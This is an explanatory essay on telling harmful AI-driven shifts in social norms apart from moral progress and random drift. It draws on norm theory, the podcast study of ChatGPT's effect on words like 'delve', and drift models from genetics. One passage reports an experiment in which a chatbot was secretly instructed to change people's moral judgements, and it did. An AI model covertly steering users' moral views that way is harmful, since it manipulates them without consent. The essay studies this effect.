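# How to tell harmful AI-driven changes in shared norms from moral progress and neutral drift

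## What does it mean to say that an AI system has shifted a norm?

Norms are the mostly unwritten rules for how people expect one another to speak and behave. They change all the time, and technology has often contributed. Mobile phones, for instance, made being unreachable something a person may have to explain. Chatbots are a newer influence. Many people now use them to draft letters, polish essays and get advice about friends and family, so chatbots supply some of the wording and moral guidance that people used to get from each other.

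A change in shared norms can harm people, bring moral progress, or leave everybody about as well off as before, as when one spelling replaces another. It is still unclear which of these an AI-driven change is. Researchers have measured the spread of chatbot vocabulary into human writing, but they know much less about any effect on moral norms. Because a change in vocabulary is different from a change in morals, we first need to define a norm.

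### Norms and conventions

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm in terms of expectations. Suppose someone cutting a cake for a group is tempted to keep the largest slice. If she follows a norm of equal division, then on Bicchieri's account she knows the rule and sees that it applies here. She believes that enough other people divide equally when they do the cutting (an empirical expectation). She also believes that enough of them think she ought to do the same (a normative expectation), and some of them may complain if she doesn't. Her preference for equal slices is conditional on both beliefs, so if she stopped holding either one, she would no longer want to comply.

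Bicchieri puts the same idea in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In her prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about her own payoff defects whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A player who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose expectations hold, ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and cooperating alone last. Her best move therefore depends on what she thinks the other will do. Two such players have two stable outcomes, both cooperating or both defecting, and which one they reach depends on their expectations.

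A norm can collapse without anyone changing their mind about right and wrong if people come to believe that others have stopped complying. Conversely, Bicchieri describes norms that everyone obeys even though most people privately dislike them, because each person assumes the others obey out of conviction. Anything that changes beliefs about what other people do and approve of can therefore shift a norm, so a chatbot could do so by telling its users what is "normal" or "generally considered rude".

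A convention, in the sense the philosopher David Lewis gave the word in 1969, deals with a different problem. In the standard example, driving on the right, the driver has no temptation to cheat, unlike the person with the cake knife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's conditions. Everyone conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to conform. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each wants everyone to conform if nearly everyone already does. There must also be another regularity, such as driving on the left, that they would all have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had been following it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

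Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from social norms. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people see that others expect and prefer them to conform, and they reproach those who do not. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that this tendency cannot define convention, since people could keep up a Lewisian convention without thinking that anybody ought to. She may well be right about the concept, but people do correct each other over the conventions that matter for AI (spelling, tone, forms of address), and for those Lewis's observation is enough. A norm, then, is a rule of conduct or speech that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to think it should be followed. A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem that some alternative would have solved equally well.

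The word "partly" allows for moral norms. Bicchieri holds that moral norms demand, at least in principle, an unconditional commitment. Her reasons for not killing people she dislikes don't depend on what others do. Yet she concedes that such commitments can fail where violence is routine, and she classes rules of justice as social norms because their value depends on most people keeping them. Ordinary moral rules, such as keeping promises or waiting one's turn, probably fall in between. People have their own reasons for keeping them but would do so less often if nobody else did.

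A norm shift is a lasting change in which norms a population holds, or in how widely it holds them. If a chatbot persuades one user to stop sending thank-you notes, no norm has shifted. Even if it persuades a million users separately, the norm has not quite shifted until they begin to expect the new behaviour from one another.

### Words and morals

Linguistic norms are often conventions. Nearly all philosophers agree that the link between a word and what it stands for is arbitrary. Lewis also explained a shared language as a convention of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try to utter only sentences that are true in the language and hearers believe them. Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson denied that convention explains how language fundamentally works, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both accepted that linguistic conventions exist, which is all we need here.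 If English speakers started writing "delve into" where they used to write "look into", they would understand each other as well as before, so the change could be neutral in value.

A shift in a norm need not be neutral, even when it only concerns wording. Suppose two friends want to eat together and can meet at either Luigi's or Fabio's. If neither cares which, each gets 1 point from meeting at either place, and switching restaurants leaves both equally well off. Now suppose one friend gets 2 points at Luigi's and 1 at Fabio's, and the other gets the reverse. Both still prefer meeting to missing each other, so either restaurant can become their habit, but a switch from Luigi's to Fabio's takes a point from the first friend and gives one to the second. A new standard for good prose could work the same way if it favoured people who already write like that and made other people's dialect look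 like a mistake. It is reasonable to guess at first that a linguistic change is neutral, but one should check whether it leaves anyone worse off.

A shift in a moral norm is seldom neutral, but the shift alone doesn't show whether the change was good. Moral norms usually protect someone because, on Bicchieri's account, social norms address situations where everyone could gain by cooperating but each person is tempted to take advantage. A norm of equal division, for example, protects whoever would otherwise get the small slice, and that person loses if the norm weakens. But the people subject to a norm can also gain when it ends, as they did with footbinding in China, another of Bicchieri's examples. Footbinding had become a condition of marriage in all but the lowest classes, and a family that spared its daughters risked ostracism.

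Some linguistic norms also carry moral weight. Bicchieri argues that conventions acquire it when breaking them starts to harm other people, or when keeping them starts to signal respect or rank. In an example she borrows from the sociologist Georg Simmel, failing to greet an acquaintance in the street conclusively proves a lack of esteem, even though a greeting proves no particular esteem. Terms for groups of people, such as ethnic minorities, migrants or disabled people, seem to work in much the same way. Several words could identify the same people equally well, but hearers take the choice of word as a sign of respect or contempt, and the people named have to live with the contempt. If a widely used chatbot settled on one such term and its users followed, it could shift both a norm of speech and a norm about how to treat people, though not every new phrase has this moral significance.

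### Routes from technology to morality

John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who write on the ethics of technology, sort the ways technology changes morality into three domains: decisional, relational and perceptual. They use "morality" to mean what people believe to be good or required and how they act on those beliefs. They leave open whether those beliefs are correct, and they do not claim that technology is the decisive cause of the changes, since ideologies, institutions and material constraints matter too.

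The decisional domain covers the options people have and the effort or risk each one involves. Danaher and Sætra's best-known case is contraception. By some estimates it cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 per cent to under 5, and in many places sex outside marriage lost its taboo. On a smaller scale, a chatbot can reduce the effort of apologising by writing a warm, well-worded apology in seconds. A written apology used to be evidence that the sender had made some effort. If it no longer is, people may stop expecting each other to write their own.

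In the relational domain, technology creates new relationships, changes what people expect within existing ones, and moves power from one party to another. Email and smartphones led many workplaces to expect prompt replies, and some countries have since legislated against this. A chatbot might lower what friends expect of one another, since people with troubles no longer need to wake a friend at night. It might equally raise expectations, if people come to expect the chatbot's patience from their friends. People similarly dispute the effects of the washing machine. On one account it freed women for paid work, and on another it mostly raised the standard for clean clothes and kept the labour at home.

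The perceptual domain concerns information, images and the models through which people understand a situation. The usual example is obstetric ultrasound, which presented the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient. Prospective parents interpreted this differently depending on what they already believed. A chatbot asked about a family quarrel may describe a sister's request for money as "crossing a boundary", leading a user who had seen the request as a favour to see it as an infringement. If many users got the same description, norms about what siblings may ask of each other could start to change.

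These chatbot cases illustrate possible routes, but they are not evidence that anyone's norms have changed in these ways. One technology can also work through several routes at once, and its effects can spread to related norms. According to one analysis that Danaher and Sætra discuss, contraception weakened the taboo on extramarital sex, which led some people to have sex without contraception, or with contraception that failed. More children were then born outside marriage, and the stigma around that faded too. An investigator who looked only at the first norm to change would have missed part of the technology's effect.

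### One comparison for the cause and another for the value

Suppose a norm has shifted since chatbots came into wide use. The change is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off or wrongs them. It is moral progress if it improves moral norms, beliefs or practice, although stricter accounts add that it must come about through improved moral capacities. If it is neither, it is neutral.

Reaching any of these verdicts about AI requires two comparisons, each with its own baseline. The causal baseline is what would have happened to the norm without the AI influence under study. Comparing the actual norm with this baseline shows how much of the change was due to AI. The evaluative baseline is the state of affairs we compare the change with when we call it better, worse or harmful.

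In an invented version of the apology example, 80 per cent of people in a town in 2022 think an apology should be in the sender's own words, and expect their neighbours to think so too. By 2026 the figure is 50 per cent. Text messages and ready-made cards had been weakening the norm for years, and without chatbots the figure would have been 70 per cent in 2026. The causal baseline is therefore 70 per cent, and chatbots account for 20 of the 30 points lost. Two residents can agree on all this and still disagree about whether the change chatbots caused is for the worse. One compares the town with its own past and misses the sincerity. The other asks how people who have been wronged ought to fare, finds that they now receive more apologies because apologising is easier, and considers the change an improvement. Similarly, a religious conservative and a liberal can accept the same account of why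 the taboo on contraception weakened, but disagree about whether that was good.

Confusing the two comparisons is probably the most common error in arguments about AI and culture, because the world just before chatbots is the easiest baseline to use for both. That world is an unreliable causal baseline, since many norms were already changing. Using it as an evaluative baseline needs a defence, since being the status quo in 2022 doesn't make a norm right. Footbinding was the status quo for a long time. One form of the error is to measure an effect of AI on people's vocabulary and report it as damage without finding anyone who is worse off. Another is to blame chatbots for how rude people have become without asking how rude they would have been anyway.

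The same confusion affects the word "drift", which describes a cause of change, namely chance in who copies whom, with no variant being favoured. Drift can do harm, so "only drift" does not mean "harmless". A norm that protects a small group can die out by chance copying, and the group's members then lose the same protection as they would if somebody had campaigned against the norm.

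## How can anyone show that AI caused a change in norms?

Nobody can observe a causal baseline. The town in the apology example has chatbots in 2026, so the figure of 70 per cent for a 2026 without them would have to be an estimate. Researchers have made the most progress with such estimates for vocabulary. In the best-measured case, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tested whether people now say the words that ChatGPT overuses (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024). The July 2026 version covers podcasts up to April 2026.

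Yakura and colleagues studied speech because a change in writing proves little about anyone's habits. Writers can paste in a chatbot's text without adopting its words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, had been processed with a language model. People speaking spontaneously can't paste in text, so Yakura and colleagues started from 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes and kept those in which at least two speakers took turns. They trained a classifier to separate scripted from spontaneous speech, using episodes that human listeners had rated for fillers, hesitations and self-corrections. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of speech.

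### Estimating speech without ChatGPT

To find out which words ChatGPT overuses, Yakura and colleagues gave several GPT models (the family behind ChatGPT) texts from before its release and asked for polished versions. For each word they compared the share of original documents containing it, $p_{\text{human}}$, with the share of edited documents containing it, $p_{\text{GPT}}$. The word's GPT score is the difference in log odds:

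$$\text{GPT score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

A score of zero means that editing left the word about as common as before, and a positive score means that editing made it more common. Nobody knows which models and prompts people used, so the published score is the median over 1,000 random mixes of them. "Delve" scored highest. When GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, edited one set of scientific abstracts, the odds of finding "delve" in an abstract rose about 380-fold.

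Next they had to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used the synthetic control method, which economists devised for cases like California's tobacco control programme. The economists had no California without the programme to compare, so they combined other states into a weighted average that had tracked California before the programme began, then checked whether California departed from that average afterwards. The podcast study uses words instead of states, and the words in the average are called donors.

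For each word under study, Yakura and colleagues first ruled out the 20 words closest to it in meaning. Someone who takes up "delve" may say "explore" less often, which would make "explore" a misleading comparison. They also ruled out words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses, keeping the half of the vocabulary with scores nearest zero. From the remainder they took the 100 words whose frequency had moved most like that of the studied word over the six years before the release. A fitting procedure then gave each donor a weight. If $d_{j,t}$ is the frequency of donor $j$ in month $t$, the estimate for the studied word is

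$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j w_j\, d_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

with the weights chosen so that the estimate stays as close as possible to the word's real frequency before the release. Five donors carry 82 per cent of the weight for "delve" in science and technology podcasts: "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars". They have nothing to do with delving, but the method only requires that this mixture rose and fell with "delve" for six years.

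The weights stay fixed after November 2022, and the mixture estimates how often "delve" would have appeared without ChatGPT. In months 13 to 18 after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than the mixture's estimate (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63 per cent).

### Checking for coincidence

A gap could also open by chance, because any word's frequency varies over time. Yakura and colleagues checked this with a placebo test, treating each of the 100 donor words in turn as if ChatGPT had promoted it. They built a mixture for each from the other donors and measured how much worse the fit became after ChatGPT's release. No donor's fit worsened as much as that of "delve", which gives a p-value of 1 in 101, about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 placebos. When they stopped screening donors by meaning and GPT score, four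 placebo words had fits that worsened at least as much as that of "delve", and the p-value rose to 0.05. ChatGPT may have affected some of those four, since the screening was meant to remove such words, but the strength of the result still depends somewhat on the choice of donors.

A study of "delve" alone would look like cherry-picking, because the word was already notorious. Yakura and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure for 3,535 words, testing whether each one's gap began to grow faster at the release. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose and eight fell. The change was credible, meaning that its 95 per cent interval excluded zero, for 13 of the words that rose and two of those that fell. When the researchers randomly shuffled the scores among the words, the average rise for the top 36 was rarely even half as large.

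The typical effect was much smaller than the one for "delve". On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7 per cent a year faster than in the counterfactuals, which puts it roughly 11 per cent above them after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report a median peak of around 50 per cent above the counterfactual, but that figure exaggerates the usual level because it takes each word at its highest point.

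"Underscore", which has one of the highest scores, was among the words whose use credibly fell. Infobae's *Estudio advierte que usar ChatGPT está cambiando la forma de ser* (2026), a press report on an earlier version of the research, lists it among the words that became more common in academic talks on YouTube. Academics often prepare their talks in writing, so that rise may have come from scripts drafted with ChatGPT, which is a good reason to trust the podcasts more.

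Yakura and colleagues also tested false launch dates, moving the supposed release month by month through the data and measuring the average change for the 36 words each time. For the 28 dates whose 18-month follow-up ended before ChatGPT's release, the average was close to zero. The average jumped at the real date and was highest for September 2023, as one might expect if people pick up words gradually.

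This check is weaker than it looks. The 28 windows overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 28 independent tests. Yakura and colleagues describe refitting the growth rates at each false date, but they don't mention building a new mixture. If they reused the original one, the flat results at the false dates are partly due to the fitting, because they chose its weights to keep the gap near zero throughout the years before ChatGPT. A stricter check would be to fit the mixture only on data from before each false date and see whether a gap opened afterwards.

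### The fall of "delve"

The rise did not last. The gap peaked around the middle of 2024, and the most recent estimates are all below the counterfactual.

| Podcast category | "Delve" in months 13 to 18 | "Delve" from November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
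| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

Other words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above theirs.

Yakura and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. Speakers may have begun to avoid "delve" after the press and social media made it known as a sign of AI text. OpenAI also changed its models. GPT-4o, which became free to use just as the gap peaked, overused "delve" much less than GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-5 uses it slightly less than human authors do. The two changes happened at about the same time, so we can't separate their effects by timing.

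The other words typical of earlier models have not fallen along with "delve", which gives some reason to favour avoidance as the explanation. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of them, so if new models were the only cause, those words should have fallen too, unless the lag is long. Avoidance would mainly affect the notorious words, and Fortune (2025) reported that many academics were deliberately keeping such words out of their work. However, "delve" fell furthest in sports podcasts and the general sample, where it had never clearly risen. Perhaps people who had never taken up the word began to avoid it too. The mixture may also be a poor guide by now, since it is being used to predict more than three years ahead. Only the general sample has an interval that excludes zero, so the claim that "delve" is now rarer than it would have been without ChatGPT is much less secure than the claim that it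 rose.

If people now use "delve" less because they are avoiding it, the fall in its use looks more like a norm shift than the earlier rise did. People who picked up the word without noticing need not have expected anyone else to use it. But someone who drops it because listeners might think less of them is acting on a belief about what others approve of, which Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. ChatGPT would then be a cause of the fall as well as the rise, because without it nobody would have had a reason to find "delve" embarrassing.

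### An experiment with cups and mugs

To test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how a person speaks, which the podcasts cannot show, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people recruited online. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that, without their knowledge, used only one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". After each of the 12 rounds, they described the target picture aloud. They then did three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot.

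During the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 61 per cent of cases and the alternative in 17 per cent. After the puzzles, the figures were 58 and 23 per cent. When asked which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because the researchers assigned the words at random, neither fashion nor the participants' existing habits can explain the difference. The experiment can't show that the effect lasts, because it took place in one sitting and participants were still describing pictures for a future player of the same game. It also had no group that played with a human partner. Yakura and colleagues note that people copy each other's words to a similar degree, so a chatbot may influence any one speaker no more than another person would. But unlike a person, one company's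 model can hold the same kind of conversation with millions of people at once.

### Where the inference could fail

Synthetic control assumes that ChatGPT's release did not change how often people used the donor words. If ChatGPT made those words more common too, the gap understates its effect on "delve", and if it made them rarer, the gap overstates it. Yakura and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, but reply that the gap would still show that words ChatGPT overuses had become more common relative to words it neither overuses nor underuses. That is true, but the 44 per cent would then no longer compare the use of "delve" with its use in a world without ChatGPT.

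Donor words can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. "Dose" carries a fifth of the weight for "delve", and people probably said it often during the 2021 vaccination campaigns. In the same podcasts, "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus" fell more steeply than any other words after the release. If the use of "dose" had halved as the pandemic faded, the mixture would be about a tenth too low, and the true rise in "delve" would be nearer 30 per cent than 44. That error would shrink the effect but not remove it. It would also be unlikely to explain why so many other words with high GPT scores rose, unless their mixtures relied on similar donors.

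The filter for spontaneous speech may also have let some scripted speech through. The classifier checked only the middle of each episode, but the word counts seem to cover whole episodes, which average 54 minutes.

Many hosts open by reading out an introduction. If they drafted it with ChatGPT, a line such as "today we delve into" would count as spontaneous speech. Leaving out the ten channels that used "delve" most made almost no difference, but that doesn't rule out the problem if thousands of hosts read out such introductions. Counting words only in the part of each episode that the classifier had judged would settle whether these introductions affected the result.

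Other events coincided with the launch too. Podcasters said "GPU" and "Python" more often as interest in machine learning grew, and "prompt" more often because they were writing prompts. To deal with this, Yakura and colleagues chose words by their GPT scores, regardless of how often the words were used later. A rival explanation would have to account for a rise in "meticulous" and "boast" in particular, starting at about the same date.

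Causation could also run the other way, because the models may have learned words that were already on the rise. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a separate study of unscripted spoken English, found a moderate increase in the use of most AI-associated words and raises the possibility that language models amplify trends they did not start. It concludes that a stronger causal claim needs more evidence. The synthetic control removes any steady trend from before the release, so the remaining concern is words whose use would have accelerated anyway.

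People who never use chatbots still hear from those who do and read what chatbots write. Sheera (2026) reports in *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* that chatbot use in the US is 49 per cent, so about half the population doesn't use them. *Czy AI zmieniła twoją mowę?*, a Polish news article from Geekweek Interia, reports that AI now produces more than a third of new text online. In a simulated network of 2,000 speakers, Yakura and colleagues linked a small share of the speakers to a single source that never changed its word. Use of that word also rose among speakers with no link to the source.

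This spillover is not a problem for the podcast study, which compares some words with others. Whatever non-users pick up from users is part of ChatGPT's effect, and for a norm it may be the most important part. But the simpler method of comparing users with non-users understates the effect, because both groups have changed. The two groups also differ to begin with. Bloom and Makridis (2026) report that 27.8 per cent of Democrats and 22.5 per cent of Republicans in the US used AI at least weekly in late 2025, a gap that disappears once they account for education, industry and occupation. Someone who compared the politics of users and non-users could easily mistake the effects of a university degree for the effects of chatbots.

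### Is there still a baseline to sample?

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that feedback between people and language models is a more fundamental problem than spillover. Developers train models on what people write and do. People who consult those models then write and act somewhat differently, and developers train later models on the results. The population's behaviour and the training data are therefore no longer independent.

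A better-known worry is that models get worse when developers train them on the output of other models. Developers can respond by keeping old data, filtering out machine-written text or paying people to write something new. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that none of this helps if the people have changed. Someone who writes an essay without a chatbot in 2026 may still have learned from chatbots what a good essay sounds like. Each remedy assumes that human behaviour free of AI influence still exists somewhere, and they doubt that it does.

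They say that nobody yet knows how common delegation is, by which they mean acting on an AI's advice in something that matters, with little checking or thought of one's own. Their evidence that chatbots have already changed people is partly the podcast study itself. Their argument is therefore a warning about what is becoming hard to measure, and it is strongest where nobody took a measurement before chatbots arrived. Podcasts recorded before the release can still be analysed later. But there may be no record of whether people in 2021 thought it rude to send a friend a machine-written condolence note, and asking them now what they thought then would be a poor substitute.

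Even without an untouched baseline, experiments could still measure the effect of additional exposure to AI, or of one model compared with another. In the synonym experiment, 96 per cent of participants had already used a chatbot, but the result is still valid because chance decided who got "mug" and who got "cup", so the two groups had similar histories. Such experiments can't measure the total effect of AI since 2022, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether AI has changed a norm.

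### What a moral norm would require

To repeat the podcast study for the norm that an apology should be in the sender's own words, a researcher would need surveys that had asked the same question regularly since well before 2022. They would also need an equivalent of the GPT score, perhaps made by asking chatbots the survey's questions and comparing their answers with those people gave before the release. The donors would be moral questions on which chatbots lean neither way.

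A study of norms would have much less data than a study of words. The podcast study had 72 monthly observations from before the release and a vocabulary of thousands of words. A survey that runs every two years gives three or four observations over the same period. If it has 20 suitable comparison questions, the lowest p-value a placebo test can produce is 1 in 21, or about 0.05, however large the effect.

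Differences in access could make up for some of this. If chatbots reached some places later than others, for reasons unrelated to local morals, the later places could show what would have happened without chatbots. Italy banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and WashU (2023) reported on researchers who used the ban to study the share prices of Italian firms. But the ban lasted only a month, and while share prices can react within a day, people need time to notice that their neighbours' apologies have changed. *Beyond Code* (2025), which used the same ban to study software developers, notes that people could get round it with virtual private networks, so the comparison probably understates ChatGPT's effect.

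The study would also have to measure behaviour, because people may keep saying that apologies should be personal while sending each other generated ones. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows how to do this for a social practice. It compares Reddit communities where people ask for information with control communities, before and after ChatGPT's release. People went on asking each other for help even though chatbots had become popular, and machine-written comments did not build up faster in those communities than in the controls. For a norm, the survey would also need to ask what people expect others to do and approve of, as well as what they think is right themselves.

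A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that follows a moral norm through a population in this way. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on individuals. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. Where the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of the cases discussed with the second chatbot barely changed.

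The chatbot pushed low first ratings up and high ones down, which complicates the result because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, even if nobody persuades them. The control cases started near the middle, at 5.4 on average, so they could not show much of this tendency. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, the result may not apply to chatbots that people ask for advice, because this one was instructed to persuade, and a change in private ratings does not show that a shared norm changed.

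*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also uses random assignment, in two preregistered studies, and it too concerns individuals' moral inclinations. A chatbot can also influence people without being instructed to persuade them. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* describes an experiment in which people read about two historical events either on Wikipedia or in summaries that a chatbot wrote without being asked for a slant. Those who read the summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions.

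A proposed field experiment, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, would come closer to everyday use. It would follow 600 to 900 adults for six months, with some using a chatbot however they like and others using one instructed to present balanced perspectives. It would measure participants' own political attitudes, so even a clear result would not show whether what they expect from each other had changed.

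## When is a change only random drift?

Yakura and colleagues could look for ChatGPT's influence because they knew which words it overuses. Most changes in speech and manners offer no such clue, and some have no cause beyond chance. A child happens to hear "snuck" more often than "sneaked", grows up saying "snuck", and passes it on to her own children. Enough accidents like this can replace one form with another even though nobody preferred the new one. Geneticists call this process "drift" when it happens to genes, and linguists have borrowed their mathematics to calculate how much change chance alone can cause.

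### Copying at random

The usual starting point is the neutral Wright-Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Imagine $N$ speakers, of whom a share $p$ say "snuck" and the rest say "sneaked". Then $N$ learners replace them. Each learner picks one of the old speakers at random and copies that person's form. Neither form is easier or more attractive, so the number of learners who end up with "snuck" is like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. On average the new share $p'$ equals the old one, but it varies around it:

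$$\operatorname{Var}(p') = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

With ten speakers split five and five, the standard deviation of each form's share in the next generation is $\sqrt{0.25/10}$, or about 16 percentage points. The chance of another even split is 25 per cent. In one possible run, the number of speakers saying "snuck" goes 5, 6, 4, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10. "Sneaked" has then disappeared, and copying alone can't bring it back. Starting from an even split among $N$ speakers, one form dies out after roughly $1.4N$ generations on average, which is 14 generations for ten speakers and 1,400 for a thousand. The chance that a form will be the survivor equals its current share.

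Real speakers don't copy one person once in their lives, but Blythe (2011) argues in *Neutral Evolution* that this matters less than it seems. In one of his models, a speaker remembers $N$ occasions on which somebody expressed a certain meaning. To express it herself, she repeats one of them at random, and her own utterance replaces another random memory. This model leads to the same equation as the first model, as do many others with several speakers, social networks or different kinds of memory. They differ mainly in how fast chance changes how common each variant is. All of them assume that people sample evenly from what they have heard, so they apply only when the variants are equivalent in function and social standing.

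$N$ can therefore differ from the number of people in a community. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, explain that it tends to grow with the size of the community, but also with how often people use a word and how long they remember hearing it. In some social networks, it depends little on the number of people.

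In the model, selection is a bias in copying. Suppose each person who says "snuck" is $1+s$ times as likely to be copied as each person who says "sneaked". If $s$ is 0.02 and a thousand speakers are evenly split, selection adds half a percentage point to the share saying "snuck" in the next generation, while chance typically moves that share by 1.6 points either way. We can therefore learn almost nothing about selection from one generation. But selection always pushes in the same direction, whereas random steps partly cancel out. Over 100 generations, selection alone would take "snuck" from 50 to 88 per cent, while drift alone would typically move it by about 15 points up or down.

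### S-shaped curves without selection

New forms often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last speakers adopt them. *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) shows that this S-shaped curve is poor evidence that something favoured the new form, although linguists have often relied on it. Newberry and colleagues ran the neutral model for $2N$ generations and got a jagged line. When they grouped the same run into five periods, as linguists group old texts, they got a smooth S.

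Averaging within each period removes the jaggedness. The S shape probably comes from the variance formula, in which $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero at either end. With a thousand speakers, chance typically moves a share of 50 per cent by 1.6 points, but a share of 2 per cent by only 0.4. A form that happens to go from rare to common will therefore tend to spread slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. Researchers also tend to study completed changes, so the random walks they see are the few that went from rare to common.

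Other processes can produce an S-shaped curve without selection. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language*, mention two such models, one in which a form keeps gaining because it has been gaining, and another in which people learn without bias while their social network changes. An S-shaped rise in a chatbot phrase would therefore not be enough to show that anything favoured it.

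### A test for selection

Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, devised a better check, the Frequency Increment Test. Suppose a researcher has measured a variant's share $L+1$ times, numbered from 0 to $L$. Before measurement $i$ the share was $p_{i-1}$, and over the time $\Delta t_i$ since then it has changed by $\Delta p_i$. She first rescales every change:

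$$Y_i = \frac{\Delta p_i}{\sqrt{2\,\Delta t_i\,p_{i-1}(1-p_{i-1})}}$$

The denominator is proportional to the change that drift would typically produce from that starting share in that time. If only drift is at work, the $Y_i$ behave roughly like independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Selection moves the mean away from zero. The researcher can therefore apply an ordinary t-test to the mean $\bar{Y}$ and the sample variance $S^2$ of the $L$ rescaled changes:

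$$t = \frac{\bar{Y}}{\sqrt{S^2/L}}$$

Under drift, this statistic follows Student's t-distribution with $L-1$ degrees of freedom. She doesn't need to know $N$, because $N$ only affects how widely the $Y_i$ scatter, and she estimates the scatter from the data. The 2 under the root cancels out for the same reason.

In one invented series, a variant's share goes from 50 per cent to 55, 62, 68 and 75 at equal intervals. In another, it goes from 50 to 65, 55, 80 and 75. The total change is the same, but the first series gives $t = 11.7$ and a p-value of about 0.001, while the second gives $t = 0.7$ and a p-value of about 0.54. The test gives a lower p-value when the share moves steadily in one direction. If chance can produce swings as large as those in the second series, it could easily have brought the share to 75 per cent without any selection.

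The test needs at least three measurements. It tends to miss weak selection, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and very strong selection, because a variant may take over between two measurements and leave nothing to analyse. When each measurement comes from a small sample, the test rules out drift too rarely.

### Thirty-six English verbs

Newberry and colleagues applied the test to verbs with two past tenses, such as "lighted" and "lit". They used the Corpus of Historical American English, which has more than 400 million words from 1810 to 2009, and found 36 suitable verbs with a total of 704,081 uses. They rejected drift at the 5 per cent level for six of the verbs. Two of these were becoming regular ("weaved" and "smelled"), as linguists would have expected, since adding "-ed" is easier to learn. The other four were becoming irregular ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove").

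If all 36 verbs had changed only by drift, tests at the 5 per cent level would still reject drift for about two of them. Newberry and colleagues therefore estimate that 30 per cent of their six rejections are false. They also warn that failing to reject drift for the other 30 verbs doesn't show that selection was absent. "Knit" probably had a slight advantage over "knitted" because it rhymes with other irregular verbs, but the advantage was too weak to detect against the random changes. Rhyme may also explain some of the moves towards irregular forms. For example, "dove" gained on "dived" at about the time cars made "drove" more common.

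They then studied "do", which English speakers began to add to sentences such as "You say not" and "Say you?" several centuries ago. They rejected drift for negative statements (p = 0.005) and negative commands (p = 0.003), but not for affirmative questions (p = 0.18) or negative ones (p = 0.27). They suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency. This may be right, but p-values of 0.18 and 0.27 show only that drift could explain the change in questions, not that selection was weaker there.

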